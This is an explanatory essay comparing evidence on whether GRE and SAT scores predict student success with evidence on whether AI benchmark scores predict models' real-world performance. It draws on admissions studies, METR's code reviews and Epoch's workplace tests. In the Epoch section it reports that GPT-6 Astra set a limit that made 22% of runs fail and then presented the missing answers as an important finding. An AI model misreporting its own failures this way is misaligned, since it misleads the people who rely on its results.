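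I think the score gaps mattered most in combination with the GRE's weak predictions. If the test had reliably predicted who would finish, a department might have kept it and tried to recruit more widely. But the GRE predicted little about research, and using it as a cut-off excluded many women and minority applicants, which made it harder to defend. Whether dropping it made PhD programs more diverse is a separate question.

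### Whom a benchmark average can hide

A university owes its applicants fair treatment, but nobody owes that to an AI model. If a benchmark underrates a model, its developer may lose sales, but the people who will use the model or depend on its answers have the strongest claim to fairness. The closest equivalent to a GRE score gap is therefore a model that works better for some of these people than for others, for example because of their language or dialect.

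Score gaps between groups are easy to see on the GRE because every test taker gets a score. A benchmark often gives a model one overall score, which can hide a large gap. For example, if a clinic tests two models on 1,000 questions from patients, 900 in English and 100 in Spanish, the models could get the same overall score even if one does much worse in Spanish.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
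| Right answers in English | 92% | 88% |
| Right answers in Spanish | 62% | 88% |
| Benchmark score | 89% | 88% |
| Expected score if half the patients write in Spanish | 77% | 88% |

Model A scores higher on the benchmark but would be a much worse choice for a clinic where half the patients write in Spanish. The numbers are invented, but gaps between languages are plausible because developers usually train language models on far more English than Spanish. The benchmark score depends on the mix of languages in its questions, and that mix may have little to do with who will use the model.

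The clinic could ask for separate scores, but these would be less precise. With only 100 Spanish questions, Model A's score of 62% has a standard error of about 5 points. A low score in one language also doesn't prove that the model is worse in that language, since a bad translation can make a question harder. As with the GRE, someone has to check whether the gap also appears in real use.

If the GRE overpredicts how well a group will do, members of that group are more likely to get in. Overprediction by an AI benchmark hurts the group instead, because its members get a worse service from the model than the buyer expected.

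Benchmark questions could also favor some families of models over others of equal ability. Claude Fable 5's refusals on Humanity's Last Exam may be an example. If it could have correctly answered some of the questions it refused, its score understates its ability compared with a model that refuses less often. The score may still be a fair guide for a customer who needs the answers.

Testers could look for such questions by comparing models with similar overall scores, as ETS does with test takers, but this would be harder. ETS has hundreds of thousands of test takers, while a benchmark may have results from a few dozen models, many of them closely related models from the same developer. Unequal access to private testing on leaderboards can also favor some developers, but that advantage comes from how they prepare for the test rather than from its questions.

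Score gaps between groups of users don't seem to have led anyone to drop a major AI benchmark. The people a model serves badly don't take the test or pay for it and may never see the score, so they have less reason to campaign against it than GRE applicants did. Testers can also keep the benchmark and respond to gaps by adding questions and reporting results for each group.

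## What happened after universities dropped their admissions tests?

Dropping the GRE seems to have had little effect on who gets into PhD programs. Where programs also retrained their admissions committees, more minority students applied and got in, but it's unclear how much of that was due to the training. Over the same years, several of the most selective American colleges dropped the SAT, looked at how their students did, and brought it back.

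### Michigan's PhD programs

*GRE-Optional Policies in PhD Admissions* (Kim, Bastedo and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of what happens when PhD programs stop requiring the GRE. It covers 182,638 applications to 117 programs at the University of Michigan between 2009 and 2020. Each program set its own GRE policy in those years, and by 2020, 39 of the 109 programs then in the data had stopped requiring scores.

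Comparing each program before and after it dropped the GRE could mislead, because applications also rise and fall for other reasons. The researchers therefore used a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose a program accepts 20% of applicants before it drops the GRE and 14% afterwards, while programs that keep the test go from 20% to 18%. The first program's rate fell by 6 points, but 2 of those points probably reflect something that affected all programs, so the estimated effect of dropping the test is a 4-point fall.

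This comparison works only if the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the policy. Nobody can observe that directly, but researchers can check whether the groups were diverging before the policy began.

Acceptance rates fell by 6.7 percentage points, with no sign of a decline before the programs changed their policies. Applications rose by 17.5%, but they had started rising a year before the change, so some of that growth might have happened anyway.

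The estimated 6.7-point fall in acceptance rates is probably too large. If the number of offers stayed the same, a 17.5% rise in applications would lower a program's rate that much only if it had been accepting about 45% of applicants, which would be very high for a PhD program at a leading university. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.2 to 13 points, so the true effect may have been much smaller.

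The table shows the estimated percentage-point change in each group's share, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the standard errors that Kim and colleagues report.

| Group | Share of applicants | Share of those admitted | Share of those enrolled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | +8.9 (3 to 14) | +9.5 (−2 to 21) | +9.6 (−12 to 31) |
| Racially minoritized Americans | +1.5 (−4 to 7) | −7.5 (−17 to 2) | +2.2 (−5 to 10) |
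| International students | −0.9 (−5 to 4) | +1.3 (−7 to 9) | −2.2 (−11 to 7) |
| First-generation college students | +0.4 (−5 to 6) | −3.2 (−11 to 4) | −1.7 (−11 to 8) |

Only the rise in women applicants is statistically significant, and it faded within about two years. The share of admitted students who were racially minoritized (Black, Latino, Native American or Pacific Islander) did fall significantly in the first year after the change, but not later. Their share of enrolled students didn't fall.

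Kim and colleagues' data provide no evidence that dropping the requirement made PhD classes more diverse, but the intervals are too wide to rule out a fairly large change in either direction. Their conclusion that the policies had a mostly negligible effect on diversity is therefore too strong.

The researchers suggest that professors became more cautious when they lost a familiar piece of information, and relied more on college grades and prestige. The average college GPA of admitted students rose by 0.17 points, which fits this explanation, but the rise just missed statistical significance.

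The study has other limits. It covers one university and ends before the pandemic, so the programs in it dropped the test by choice. More than half of the 39 programs dropped it in the last two years of the data, which left little time for slower effects to appear. Most of the 39 were in the humanities and life sciences, and few programs in engineering, the physical sciences or the social sciences had changed their policies, so the programs that dropped the test and those that kept it differed a good deal by field.

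The GRE was also optional rather than banned in those years. Michigan has since stopped PhD programs from using scores at all, and that may have different effects.

### Rating the same application with and without scores

GRE scores can affect both who applies and how a committee judges the applicants. In *A Randomized Study to Assess the Effect of Including the Graduate Record*, Dang, Rerolle and colleagues (2021) tested only the effect on judgment, using 198 applications to two doctoral programs in population health at the University of California, San Francisco. Four reviewers, drawn at random from a pool of 14, rated each application. Two saw the applicant's GRE scores, and the other two got a copy with every mention of the scores removed, even from the letters of recommendation.

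Ratings ran from 1 (best) to 10. Seeing the scores made ratings 0.15 points worse for most applicants and 0.02 points worse for those from underrepresented minorities. So the scores gave minority applicants a relative advantage of 0.13 points, with a 95% confidence interval from an advantage of 0.55 to a disadvantage of 0.29. Ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.9, so even a disadvantage of 0.29 points would be small.

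This is surprising, because the minority applicants' quantitative scores averaged the 44th percentile and everyone else's the 74th. If reviewers had relied heavily on the scores, seeing them should have hurt the minority applicants. The most likely explanation is that reviewers gave the scores little weight. The programs had encouraged them to consider the whole application. In *Instructional Set Moderates the Effect of GRE on Faculty Appraisals of Applicant*, a study of 271 professors, Hernández-Colón, Caño and colleagues (2021) found that what professors were told beforehand affected how much GRE scores swayed their judgment.

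The San Francisco result is good evidence about committees that already discount the GRE, but much weaker evidence about departments with a cut-off, where a low score can end an application before anyone reads it. The experiment also covered only the first round of ratings. The programs could see the scores when they made their real decisions, so that the study wouldn't harm any applicant.

### Programs that changed more than the test

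The more encouraging results come from California, where the education researcher Julie Posselt and the physicist Casey Miller led a project to change how science and engineering PhD programs choose students. Professors attended two workshops on inequities in admissions and alternatives to the usual process. The project encouraged them to agree on criteria in advance, score every application against a written rubric, and judge applicants' achievements in light of their opportunities.

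*Reconstructing PhD Admissions Through Organizational Learning* (Rosinger, Posselt and Miller, 2024) compared the three admissions cycles before the workshops with the three after they began. In the average program, the number of racially minoritized applicants rose from 27 to 42, the number admitted from 5 to 9, and the number enrolled from 2.5 to 4. The number of women enrolled rose from 10 to 11.5, but this change wasn't statistically significant.

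Most of the increase in admissions seems to have come from the larger number of applicants. If programs had kept admitting minoritized applicants at the old rate, 42 applicants would have produced about 8 offers instead of 9. Recruitment may therefore have mattered more than the new ways of reviewing applications.

It's hard to tell what caused the increase. There was no comparison group, and the organizers had picked programs because they were ready to change. Numbers had begun to rise a year or two before the workshops. Only 17 of the 26 programs supplied admissions data, and the later years included the pandemic and the protests after the murder of George Floyd. Rosinger and colleagues made a rough comparison with state and national trends and found that the growth in minoritized applicants and admitted students was larger than elsewhere, but the growth in enrolled students wasn't consistently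 larger.

The project also can't isolate the effect of dropping the GRE, because programs changed several things together. The share of programs that didn't require the GRE rose from 38% to 85%, though the 38% comes from only eight survey responses. In interviews for *Redefining Merit Through New Routines* (Posselt, Southern and colleagues, 2023), professors described long arguments over whether to give up a piece of data. An engineer said the department used to overemphasize the GRE and "now we essentially ignore it, unless it's devastatingly bad".

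The Michigan and California findings are compatible. Dropping a test requirement may have little effect if the same people keep judging similar applicants by the same standards, and more if a program also changes its recruiting and standards. But the Michigan research has the stronger design, and the California results could partly reflect which programs chose to take part.

### Did students admitted without scores do worse?

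There is little direct evidence on how PhD students admitted without GRE scores have done. The closest comes from a small Vanderbilt program that Sealy and colleagues studied. Its admissions committee ignored the students' scores, and nearly all of them earned a PhD.

Better evidence may come soon, as more of the students admitted after most programs dropped the requirement finish their degrees. A biomedical PhD takes nearly six years, so many who entered in 2021 or 2022 are still enrolled. But they will be hard to compare with earlier students, because the pandemic disrupted their research or their college years. And a department that no longer collects scores can't check whether its low scorers did worse than its high scorers, only whether its students as a whole are doing better or worse than they used to.

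### The return of the SAT

Test centers for the SAT and its competitor, the ACT, also closed in 2020, and hundreds of American colleges made the tests optional for undergraduate applicants. But some of the most selective colleges soon required scores again. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology did so in 2022, and Dartmouth followed in February 2024, as WFAE (2024) reported. Yale did the same that month, though it let applicants send Advanced Placement or International Baccalaureate exam results instead.

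At that point, few others seemed likely to follow. Fortune (2024) noted that most selective colleges were keeping their test-optional policies and that Harvard had extended its own. Seven weeks later, Harvard and Caltech announced they would require tests again (Lorin, 2024, *Harvard becomes latest Ivy League school to backtrack on SAT admissions requirement*).

Princeton announced in October 2025 that it would require test scores again. In May 2026 Yale stopped accepting other exams in place of the SAT or ACT, according to Bloomberg Law's *Columbia Moves to Require Standardized Tests Again* (2026). Columbia was the last Ivy League university to bring back its requirement. It announced the change in June 2026, effective for students applying in 2027–28 (Columbia University, *Update on Columbia College and Columbia Engineering Testing Policy*). According to Higher Ed Dive, Columbia said a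 multiyear faculty review had found scores to be "a useful indicator of potential student success".

### What Dartmouth found

Dartmouth's president asked four professors to study the college's records. In their *Report From Working Group on the Role of Standardized Test Scores* (Cascio, Sacerdote and colleagues, 2024), SAT scores explained about 22% of the variance in first-year grades (a correlation of 0.47). High school grades explained 9%, and the two together explained 25%. Adding SAT scores to high school grades therefore raised the variance explained by 16 percentage points, compared with only 3 for adding high school grades to SAT scores. By comparison, the GRE quantitative score explains about 6% of the variance in first-year graduate grades, before any correction for range restriction.

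The professors also argued that making the test optional had hurt some of the applicants it was supposed to help. Dartmouth reads scores in context, so a 1400 out of 1600 counts for more from a high school where scores are low. But applicants could see from published figures that 1400 was well below the usual range for Dartmouth students, and many withheld scores that would have helped them.

Some applicants sent their scores but asked the college not to consider them. Among less-advantaged applicants who scored between 1450 and 1490, the college admitted 2% of those who made this request and 7.4% of those who let it use their scores. Cascio and colleagues estimate that about 1,000 less-advantaged applicants a year withheld scores above 1400. If revealing those scores had raised each applicant's chance of admission by the same 5.4 percentage points, the college would have admitted about 54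 more of them each year.

That estimate is uncertain because applicants chose whether to hide their scores, and those who hid them may have had weaker applications in other ways. But hiding a score made little difference for more-advantaged applicants, which suggests that the score itself mattered. The estimate of 1,000 also assumes that the 19% of hidden scores the college later saw were typical of the rest.

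Results from other colleges were similar. *Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at Ivy-Plus Colleges* (Friedman, Sacerdote and colleagues, 2025) used records from several colleges in a group made up of the eight Ivy League universities, Chicago, Duke, MIT and Stanford. Students with a perfect SAT score had first-year grade averages 0.43 points higher than students with a 1200. The gap between students with high school averages of 4.0 and 3.2 was less than 0.1 points, according to a summary by the Overdeck Family Foundation. Students from less-advantaged backgrounds didn't, on average, get higher grades than their test scores predicted.

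### Objections to the SAT studies

These studies mostly measure first-year grades, but colleges also care whether students graduate. A 2020 University of Chicago study found that high school grades were better than ACT scores at predicting who finished college. Elaine Allensworth, one of its authors, told The Brown Daily Herald (2024) that the study followed a general population of students, starting before colleges selected them, while the Ivy-Plus study included only students at very selective colleges.

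Her point is about range restriction. Nearly everyone at Dartmouth had excellent high school grades, so differences in grades could explain little about who did well there. Grades would probably be a much better predictor among all American high school students. But Dartmouth has to choose among applicants who also tend to have excellent grades, so the comparison in its own data is more relevant to that decision than one in the general population.

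EconoFact's *Did Dartmouth researchers find that a test optional policy reduced its admission* (2024) accepts the finding for Dartmouth but says it may not hold elsewhere, so other colleges shouldn't simply copy Dartmouth. A college that didn't read scores in context might admit fewer disadvantaged students after bringing the test back. Andrew Ho, an education professor at Harvard, told NPR (2024) that people tend to misinterpret numbers and give them too much weight. That tendency is a reason to train admissions staff, but it doesn't weaken the evidence that scores predict grades.

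### The University of California's review

In 2020 the Regents, the governing board of the University of California (UC), voted unanimously to remove the SAT from admissions, against the advice of the university's Academic Senate (Piedmont Exedra, *A new review of the SAT at University of California is coming*). UC later went further than making tests optional and stopped considering scores altogether.

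In May 2026 more than 1,400 faculty members signed a letter calling for the tests to return for science and engineering applicants, and two weeks later a faculty board agreed to reconsider, according to Brumer (2026) in UCLA's student newspaper. By August the letter had more than 3,000 signatures from faculty in those fields (Daily Bruin, 2026, *UC’s consideration of standardized testing return raises preparedness questions*). A California State Senate (2026) letter that month also called for the tests to return, citing a UC San Diego report that new students had become much less prepared over five years.

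The evidence so far is mixed. Administrators told the UC Regents in September that more UCLA students were staying enrolled and graduating than before the university dropped the tests (Daily Bruin, 2026, *UC Regents discuss standardized testing amid calls to reinstate requirements*). In November, researchers told the Regents that UCLA and Berkeley had admitted a more diverse group of students since the change, but that students were less prepared (Daily Bruin, 2026, *UC Regents hear research on standardized testing requirements, diversity*).

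Both could be true, because colleges can help poorly prepared students graduate, and students who struggle with calculus can switch subjects. A fall in readiness doesn't show that dropping the SAT was a mistake, since the same students also lost months of normal schooling to the pandemic. A useful review would compare students with similar high school grades but different SAT scores, if it can get them.

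The Senate's chair, Ahmet Palazoglu, said in a statement that the faculty board must report by February 12, 2027, and that the Regents should receive its recommendations by June. The timing is partly a response to the letters, but the Senate had also endorsed a recommendation in 2020 to check within five years whether the tests still added anything, according to the UC Academic Senate's instructions for the review.

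### Why the SAT recovered and the GRE mostly didn't

The SAT has so far recovered at only a small number of colleges, most of them very selective, but the GRE has had no similar recovery. This is partly because there is stronger evidence that the SAT predicts an outcome colleges care about. First-year students mainly take courses, so a test that predicts grades predicts how well they will do in much of their work. PhD students spend most of their time on research, and the GRE predicts research performance poorly if at all.

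A test requirement is also harder to restore in PhD admissions than in college admissions. A college has one admissions office with professional staff, and its president can restore a requirement for all applicants at once. Professors in each department run PhD admissions, and Posselt and colleagues describe the process as informal and inherited from one year to the next. To bring back the GRE across Michigan, the graduate school would have to overrule more than 100 programs, or each program would have to be persuaded separately.

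Inertia probably mattered too. Harvard had extended its test-optional policy rather than making it permanent, so it would have had to decide again anyway, while PhD programs that had dropped the GRE for good did not. But inertia can't be the whole explanation, because Columbia reversed its test-optional policy even though it had extended it in 2023 without an end date.

Colleges can also learn whether a test works much faster than PhD programs can. A correlation of 0.47, like the SAT's at Dartmouth, takes only about 33 students to detect with 80% probability. A correlation of 0.2, roughly what the GRE has with graduate grades, takes about 194. Dartmouth enrolls more than 1,000 new students a year and has grades for all of them within months. A PhD program that enrolls 15 students a year would need 13 years to reach 194, and several more to learn whether the last of them finish. It could pool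 its data with other departments, but grades and completion rates mean different things in chemistry and history.

Competition among universities probably adds to the difference. Once most of the Ivy League required the SAT again, ambitious applicants had to take it, so Columbia had little to lose by asking for it. A PhD program that brought back the GRE on its own would make applicants pay for a test that few of its rivals ask for, and some applicants would go elsewhere.

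Dartmouth could make its case because it had scores for most of its students, including some that applicants had asked it not to use, and could link them to grades. Many PhD programs no longer collect scores, so they can't tell from their own records whether the GRE would help them choose better students. Similarly, a company that doesn't record how AI models perform after it chooses them can't tell from its own records whether benchmarks helped it choose better ones.

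## Do benchmark scores predict how AI models perform in real use?

Benchmark scores predict other benchmark scores very well, and models with much higher scores also seem to do better in real work. But a score can badly overstate how much a model can do without help, and scores are poor predictors of which of several leading models will be best at a particular job.

The evidence on AI benchmarks is more limited than that on the GRE. Researchers have compared the GRE scores of tens of thousands of graduate students with their grades. The larger studies of AI models mostly compare benchmarks with one another, and the studies that measure real work each cover only a few models.

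### Models that take the GRE

When OpenAI introduced GPT-4 in March 2023, it published the model's results on exams written for people, including the GRE. GPT-4 scored 169 on the verbal section, 163 on the quantitative section and 4 out of 6 on the essay. Its verbal score was in the top few percent of test takers, while its essay score was about average. Reports on Llama 3 and Claude 3 later included similar tables of exam scores.

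A person with GPT-4's GRE scores would have been a plausible applicant to many PhD programs. The evidence on what GRE scores predict comes entirely from studies of people, so it may not apply to GPT-4.

In *How Do We Evaluate Large Language Models?* (2025), Fauss, a research scientist at ETS, explains why that evidence doesn't carry over to models. A model can ace the SAT but will never go to college, so it has no grades to compare with its score. A person who answers algebra questions correctly has probably learned the rules of algebra, but it's much less clear how a model gets its answers. Test writers also allow for differences in literacy but assume that everyone can count, whereas language models are highly literate and may lack basic skills.

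Sühr, Salaudeen and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, make a similar argument using the idea of *measurement invariance*, which means that a test works the same way in two groups. They write the answer to a single question as

answer = α + λ × trait + noise

Here α is the expected answer when the trait is zero, and λ is how strongly the answer depends on the trait. If α or λ differs between people and models, the same total score can mean different things for each.

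Their clearest example is a personality test on which people rate statements from 1 to 5. Human averages on its five traits range from 2.89 to 3.66. Half of the statements count in reverse, so agreeing with "I am quiet" lowers the score for extraversion. A model that strongly agrees with everything gets 5 on half the statements and 1 on the other half. Its average of 3 looks like an ordinary person's score, although the model has described itself as both outgoing and quiet. Some fairly large models seem to answer this way.

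These are good reasons not to assume that a model with a PhD student's GRE scores can do a PhD student's work, but the scores may still have some predictive value. If models with higher GRE scores proved more useful to a company, the company could use the scores without knowing what they measure. Sühr and colleagues accept that researchers could calibrate existing tests for use on models.

Even with a test written specially for AI, someone has to collect both scores and real-use outcomes for many models to find out whether the scores predict the outcomes. Researchers have mostly collected only the scores.

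### One factor behind many scores

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. He proposed that a single general factor contributed to performance on all of them. Researchers now look for such factors in benchmark scores with *factor analysis*, a method for explaining the correlations among many scores by a few hidden quantities. *Common variance* is the variation in scores that the benchmarks share.

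In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) applied this method to a public leaderboard as it stood on July 6, 2026. The data covered twelve benchmarks and 421 model configurations (one model can appear several times with different settings). The main results come from only the 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks.

Scores on every pair of benchmarks were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. When Zhu extracted three factors, the first accounted for 74.5% of the common variance. So most of the difference between these models is that some score higher than others on nearly every benchmark.

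Release date explains about half of the variance in models' positions on this factor. Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates with reading ability because both increase with age. Similarly, newer models are better at both mathematics and using software tools, so scores on the two rise together even if neither skill helps with the other.

After Zhu adjusted every benchmark for release date, the first factor's share fell to 59.6%. The 95% confidence interval for that drop includes zero, so its size is very uncertain.

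In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) studied a large set of results from a leaderboard of older open models and found that the dominant factor in the scores was largely a proxy for model size. According to Zhu, adjusting for size lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48, which leaves much of the correlation unexplained by size. Kearns also found that a statistical model that separated size from capabilities predicted results on new tasks better than one that didn't.

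Newer and larger models are more capable, so the effects of date and size on benchmark scores are not errors. Someone deciding whether to replace a two-year-old model should want a score that reflects this difference. But the part of the score that depends on release date doesn't help someone choose between two models released in the same month.

### Predicting benchmarks from benchmarks

Four of Zhu's twelve benchmarks are "economic", meaning they imitate paid professional work or multi-step tasks that involve using tools. One is GDPval, which consists of tasks from a range of occupations. Zhu tried to predict the scores on each economic benchmark from the scores on the other eleven benchmarks.

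A simple average of the other benchmarks explained 77% of the variance in the held-out scores, and using three factors instead raised this to 81%. The improvement was small but statistically significant, and it was clear for three of the four economic benchmarks individually. However, the average did better than the three factors under tree-based methods, which fitted the economic scores less well.

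The extra factors seem to contain some information that an overall index misses, but that information doesn't seem specific to economic work, because the factors also improved predictions for the other eight benchmarks. Zhu kept the other three economic benchmarks among the predictors, so the results don't show how well academic tests alone would predict economic ones.

Zhu predicted benchmark scores from other benchmark scores and explained 77% of the variance, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.88. The equivalent for the GRE would be to predict people's scores on another standardized test. It would therefore be unfair to the GRE to compare 0.88 with the quantitative score's observed correlation with first-year graduate grades, which is only 0.24.

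GDPval resembles real work more than algebra questions do, but it is still a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A model that is good at working out what graders want could score well on all twelve benchmarks and still do poor work for an employer. Zhu acknowledges that the analysis does not establish whether the scores predict performance on real professional tasks.

### Do the labels help?

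A buyer who needs a model for legal analysis might look for a high score on a benchmark labeled "reasoning." In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested whether such labels mean much. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and dropped eight of the benchmarks because of saturation or formatting problems. They grouped the remaining 48 by what they were supposed to measure and compared how each one ranked the models.

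Desai and colleagues found that scores on reasoning benchmarks often correlated about as strongly with scores on knowledge benchmarks as with each other. If the labels "reasoning" and "knowledge" were informative, the reasoning benchmarks should correlate more strongly with each other. So a high score on a reasoning benchmark might be no better a sign of reasoning ability than a high score on a knowledge benchmark.

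This may be partly because the models differed so much in strength. The open models ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, and a very small model will do badly at both reasoning and knowledge. Desai and colleagues didn't adjust for general ability, and the labels might matter more among models of similar strength.

Safety benchmarks often ranked models differently, even when they had the same label. A model that ranked high on one test of bias or refusal could rank low on another. A good result on one safety benchmark is therefore weak evidence about the others. The tests aren't necessarily bad, since refusing to help with a crime and refusing to write an insult may be different behaviors.

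In the part of the data where Desai and colleagues could compare scoring format with subject label, sharing a format predicted agreement between benchmarks about twice as strongly as sharing a label. Benchmarks that used an AI model as the judge were especially likely to agree with one another.

A benchmark's label can mislead readers about what it measures. For example, a typical question on BBQ, a widely reported bias test, says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to know. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Model rankings by accuracy on BBQ were closer to rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to rankings on other bias benchmarks. When developers report bias results for a new model, BBQ is often the only bias test they include.

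### Medical advice

The best way to test a benchmark is to compare its scores with an outside measure. In 2025, Andrew Bean and colleagues reported a randomized trial of chatbots that give medical advice to the public.

Researchers gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom descriptions of everyday medical situations and asked them what might be wrong and what to do about it. Some used one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the others used any source they liked, such as a search engine.

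When the researchers gave the same situations directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People who used those models named one less than 34.5% of the time, no more often than people without them. The models chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases, compared with less than 44.2% for the people who used them.

Much of the trouble arose in the conversation, where people left out important symptoms and didn't always recognize the right suggestion when a model made it. A benchmark of medical questions measures what a model can do with a complete description, which patients rarely provide.

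The participants were acting out situations rather than seeking help for themselves, and newer models may be better at asking for missing details. The trial tested only three models, too few to show whether models with higher scores help people more. It did show that a model on its own can be nearly three times as accurate as the people who rely on it.

### Code that passes its tests

A model can write code that passes a test but that nobody wants. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. The model writes a change to the code, and automated tests check whether it works. In a real project, the people who maintain the code would also read the change before accepting it.

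METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compared these two standards (a PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to the code). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 changes written by five models released between 2024 and late 2025. It didn't tell the reviewers whether a person or a model had written each change.

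On average, the models passed the automated tests on about 56% of the 95 problems in the sample, but the maintainers would have accepted the models' changes on only about 21%.

That gap is larger than the benchmark's actual error, because maintainers are inconsistent. METR also gave the maintainers 47 changes written by people, all of which the projects had already accepted, and they accepted only 68% of them. METR treated that as the highest rate anyone could expect and adjusted the models' rate upward to a little over 30%, which left a gap of about 24 percentage points.

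The adjustment is uncertain because it depends on only 47 changes. The gap would be about 18 points if the true acceptance rate for human work were as low as 55%, and about 30 points if it were as high as 81%. Either way, a score of 56% does not mean that a model can solve 56% of the problems to a maintainer's satisfaction.

The maintainers rejected some changes for poor style and others because they broke another part of the code or didn't fix the problem. METR doesn't think these rejections show a fixed limit on what the models can do, because the models had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after a review. Better instructions might also have prevented some of the failures. A benchmark score may therefore be closer to what a model could achieve with supervision than to what it does alone.

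In an earlier trial, METR tested whether AI tools help people work faster. In the first half of 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The developers had expected AI to save them time, but they took 19% longer when they could use it. METR found this surprising partly because the leading models of the time could already solve 40 to 52% of the problems on SWE-bench Verified.

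In a follow-up reported in February 2026, however, METR estimated that developers from the original trial now took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The estimate may understate the benefit, because some developers no longer wanted to work without AI and so stayed out of the study or held back tasks on which they expected it to help a lot.

The change is consistent with the rise in benchmark scores over the same period, but the developers had also gained more practice with the tools. Neither trial compared models with different scores, so the trials are better evidence of how much AI helped at the time than of whether benchmark scores predict which model helps most.

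### Two models with the same index score

Epoch AI, a research group, is well placed to compare benchmark scores with real work because it publishes an index that combines many benchmarks into one scale and has tested leading models on its own employees' work.

Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the first round of this test. Six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model got a workspace, a Google account and roughly the information a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

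Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) count this as failure in *We tried to automate Epoch* because Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision if an employee had submitted it. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models it was testing.

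The value of a model's work can jump when its quality passes some threshold. Work that is two-thirds right may save little time if someone has to find and fix the mistakes. Once Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart on its first try, Epoch removed that task from the test and began to automate it. A steadily rising benchmark score won't show when a model is about to reach that threshold for a particular job.

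In November, Epoch tested newer versions of both models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. They were roughly tied on Epoch's index, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 scored 82% on Epoch's tasks and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65%. None of the six models in that round met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

A difference of 17 points would matter a lot to an employer, but a small set of tasks can't measure it precisely. Suppose the gap between the two models typically varied by 25 points from one task to the next. With 11 tasks, as in the first round, the average gap would have a standard error of about 7.5 points. The 17-point difference would probably not be due to chance alone, but the true gap could be anywhere from very small to more than 30 points.

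Another test of professional work put the same two companies' models in a different order. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance, though they considered it bad at software engineering. They chose fields where they expect the most advanced models to be most valuable, and Epoch doesn't work in those fields.

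Both results could be right, because "real work," like success in a PhD program, can be judged by more than one criterion. The best model for a law firm may not be the best one for a research group.

Scores for specific subjects may help predict real use. Lee split Epoch's index by subject in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. At the time, GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 overall, 166 to 164, but trailed it in software engineering, 164 to 167. A company that used only the overall index to choose a model for writing code would have picked the one with the lower software score. This comparison doesn't show whether the software score would have predicted better code at that company.

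### Large differences are more informative

The case for benchmarks is strongest when the models being compared differ widely. METR's data on code are a good example because the maintainers reviewed work from several generations of models. The rises in the table refer to the share of the 95 problems where each model passed the automated tests.

| From one model to the next | Rise in automated score | What changed in the maintainers' reviews |
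|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22 points | Many more changes accepted |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus | 9 points | Hardly any more accepted, but more rejected only for code quality |
| Claude 4 Opus to Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 3 points | Mostly better code quality |

The largest rise in score came with a large improvement by the maintainers' standard. The 9-point rise came with almost no increase in accepted changes, although more of the rejected changes worked and were rejected only for being untidy. GPT-5 scored within about two points of the two newest Claude models in the table, but METR found its code quality substantially worse. The scores didn't reflect that difference because the automated tests don't check code quality.

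METR also found weakly significant evidence that maintainers' acceptance rate for the models' work was rising more slowly than the models' automated scores, by about 10 percentage points a year. That would mean the benchmark was getting less accurate as models improved. The difference mostly disappeared when METR looked only at models that were the best available at release.

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and video animation, at least as well as a paid professional did. Human evaluators judge the results. When the index launched, the best agent did so on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety later reported scores of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5 in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

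So models have become much more useful to a paying client over a period when their benchmark scores also rose. Some of the gain in usefulness came from better software around the models, which only the newer ones had. And 15.8% is still far below what someone might expect from a model that correctly answers most of a set of expert-level academic questions.

Epoch's tests of models on its own work also suggest that models with lower benchmark scores do worse in real use. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the leading closed models in these tests and struggled even with well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis. The best open-weight model was also about six or seven months behind on Epoch's cybersecurity index, though the comparison is loose because that index covers a different subject.

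None of this evidence gives a correlation like the GRE's, and one would be hard to calculate from so few models. Still, someone who used benchmark scores to avoid models from two years ago would probably choose well. METR's study is among the strongest evidence against taking scores literally, but METR says benchmarks can still help people compare models.

### Why comparisons of leading models look so bad

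Journalists and buyers mostly compare the few best models, whose scores are nearly the same. Within such a narrow range, even a good benchmark looks useless, just as GRE scores predict little among students who all scored high.

In October 2026, five leading models scored between 166 and 169 on Epoch's index, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. Suppose the standard deviation among all models released over several years is 12 points, and the index correlates at 0.9 with usefulness at some job. The 0.9 is invented and probably too high. If each point of score predicts the same gain in usefulness at every level, with the same scatter around the prediction, the correlation depends on which models we compare.

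| Models compared | Standard deviation of index | Correlation with usefulness | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models from several years | 12 | 0.90 | 81% |
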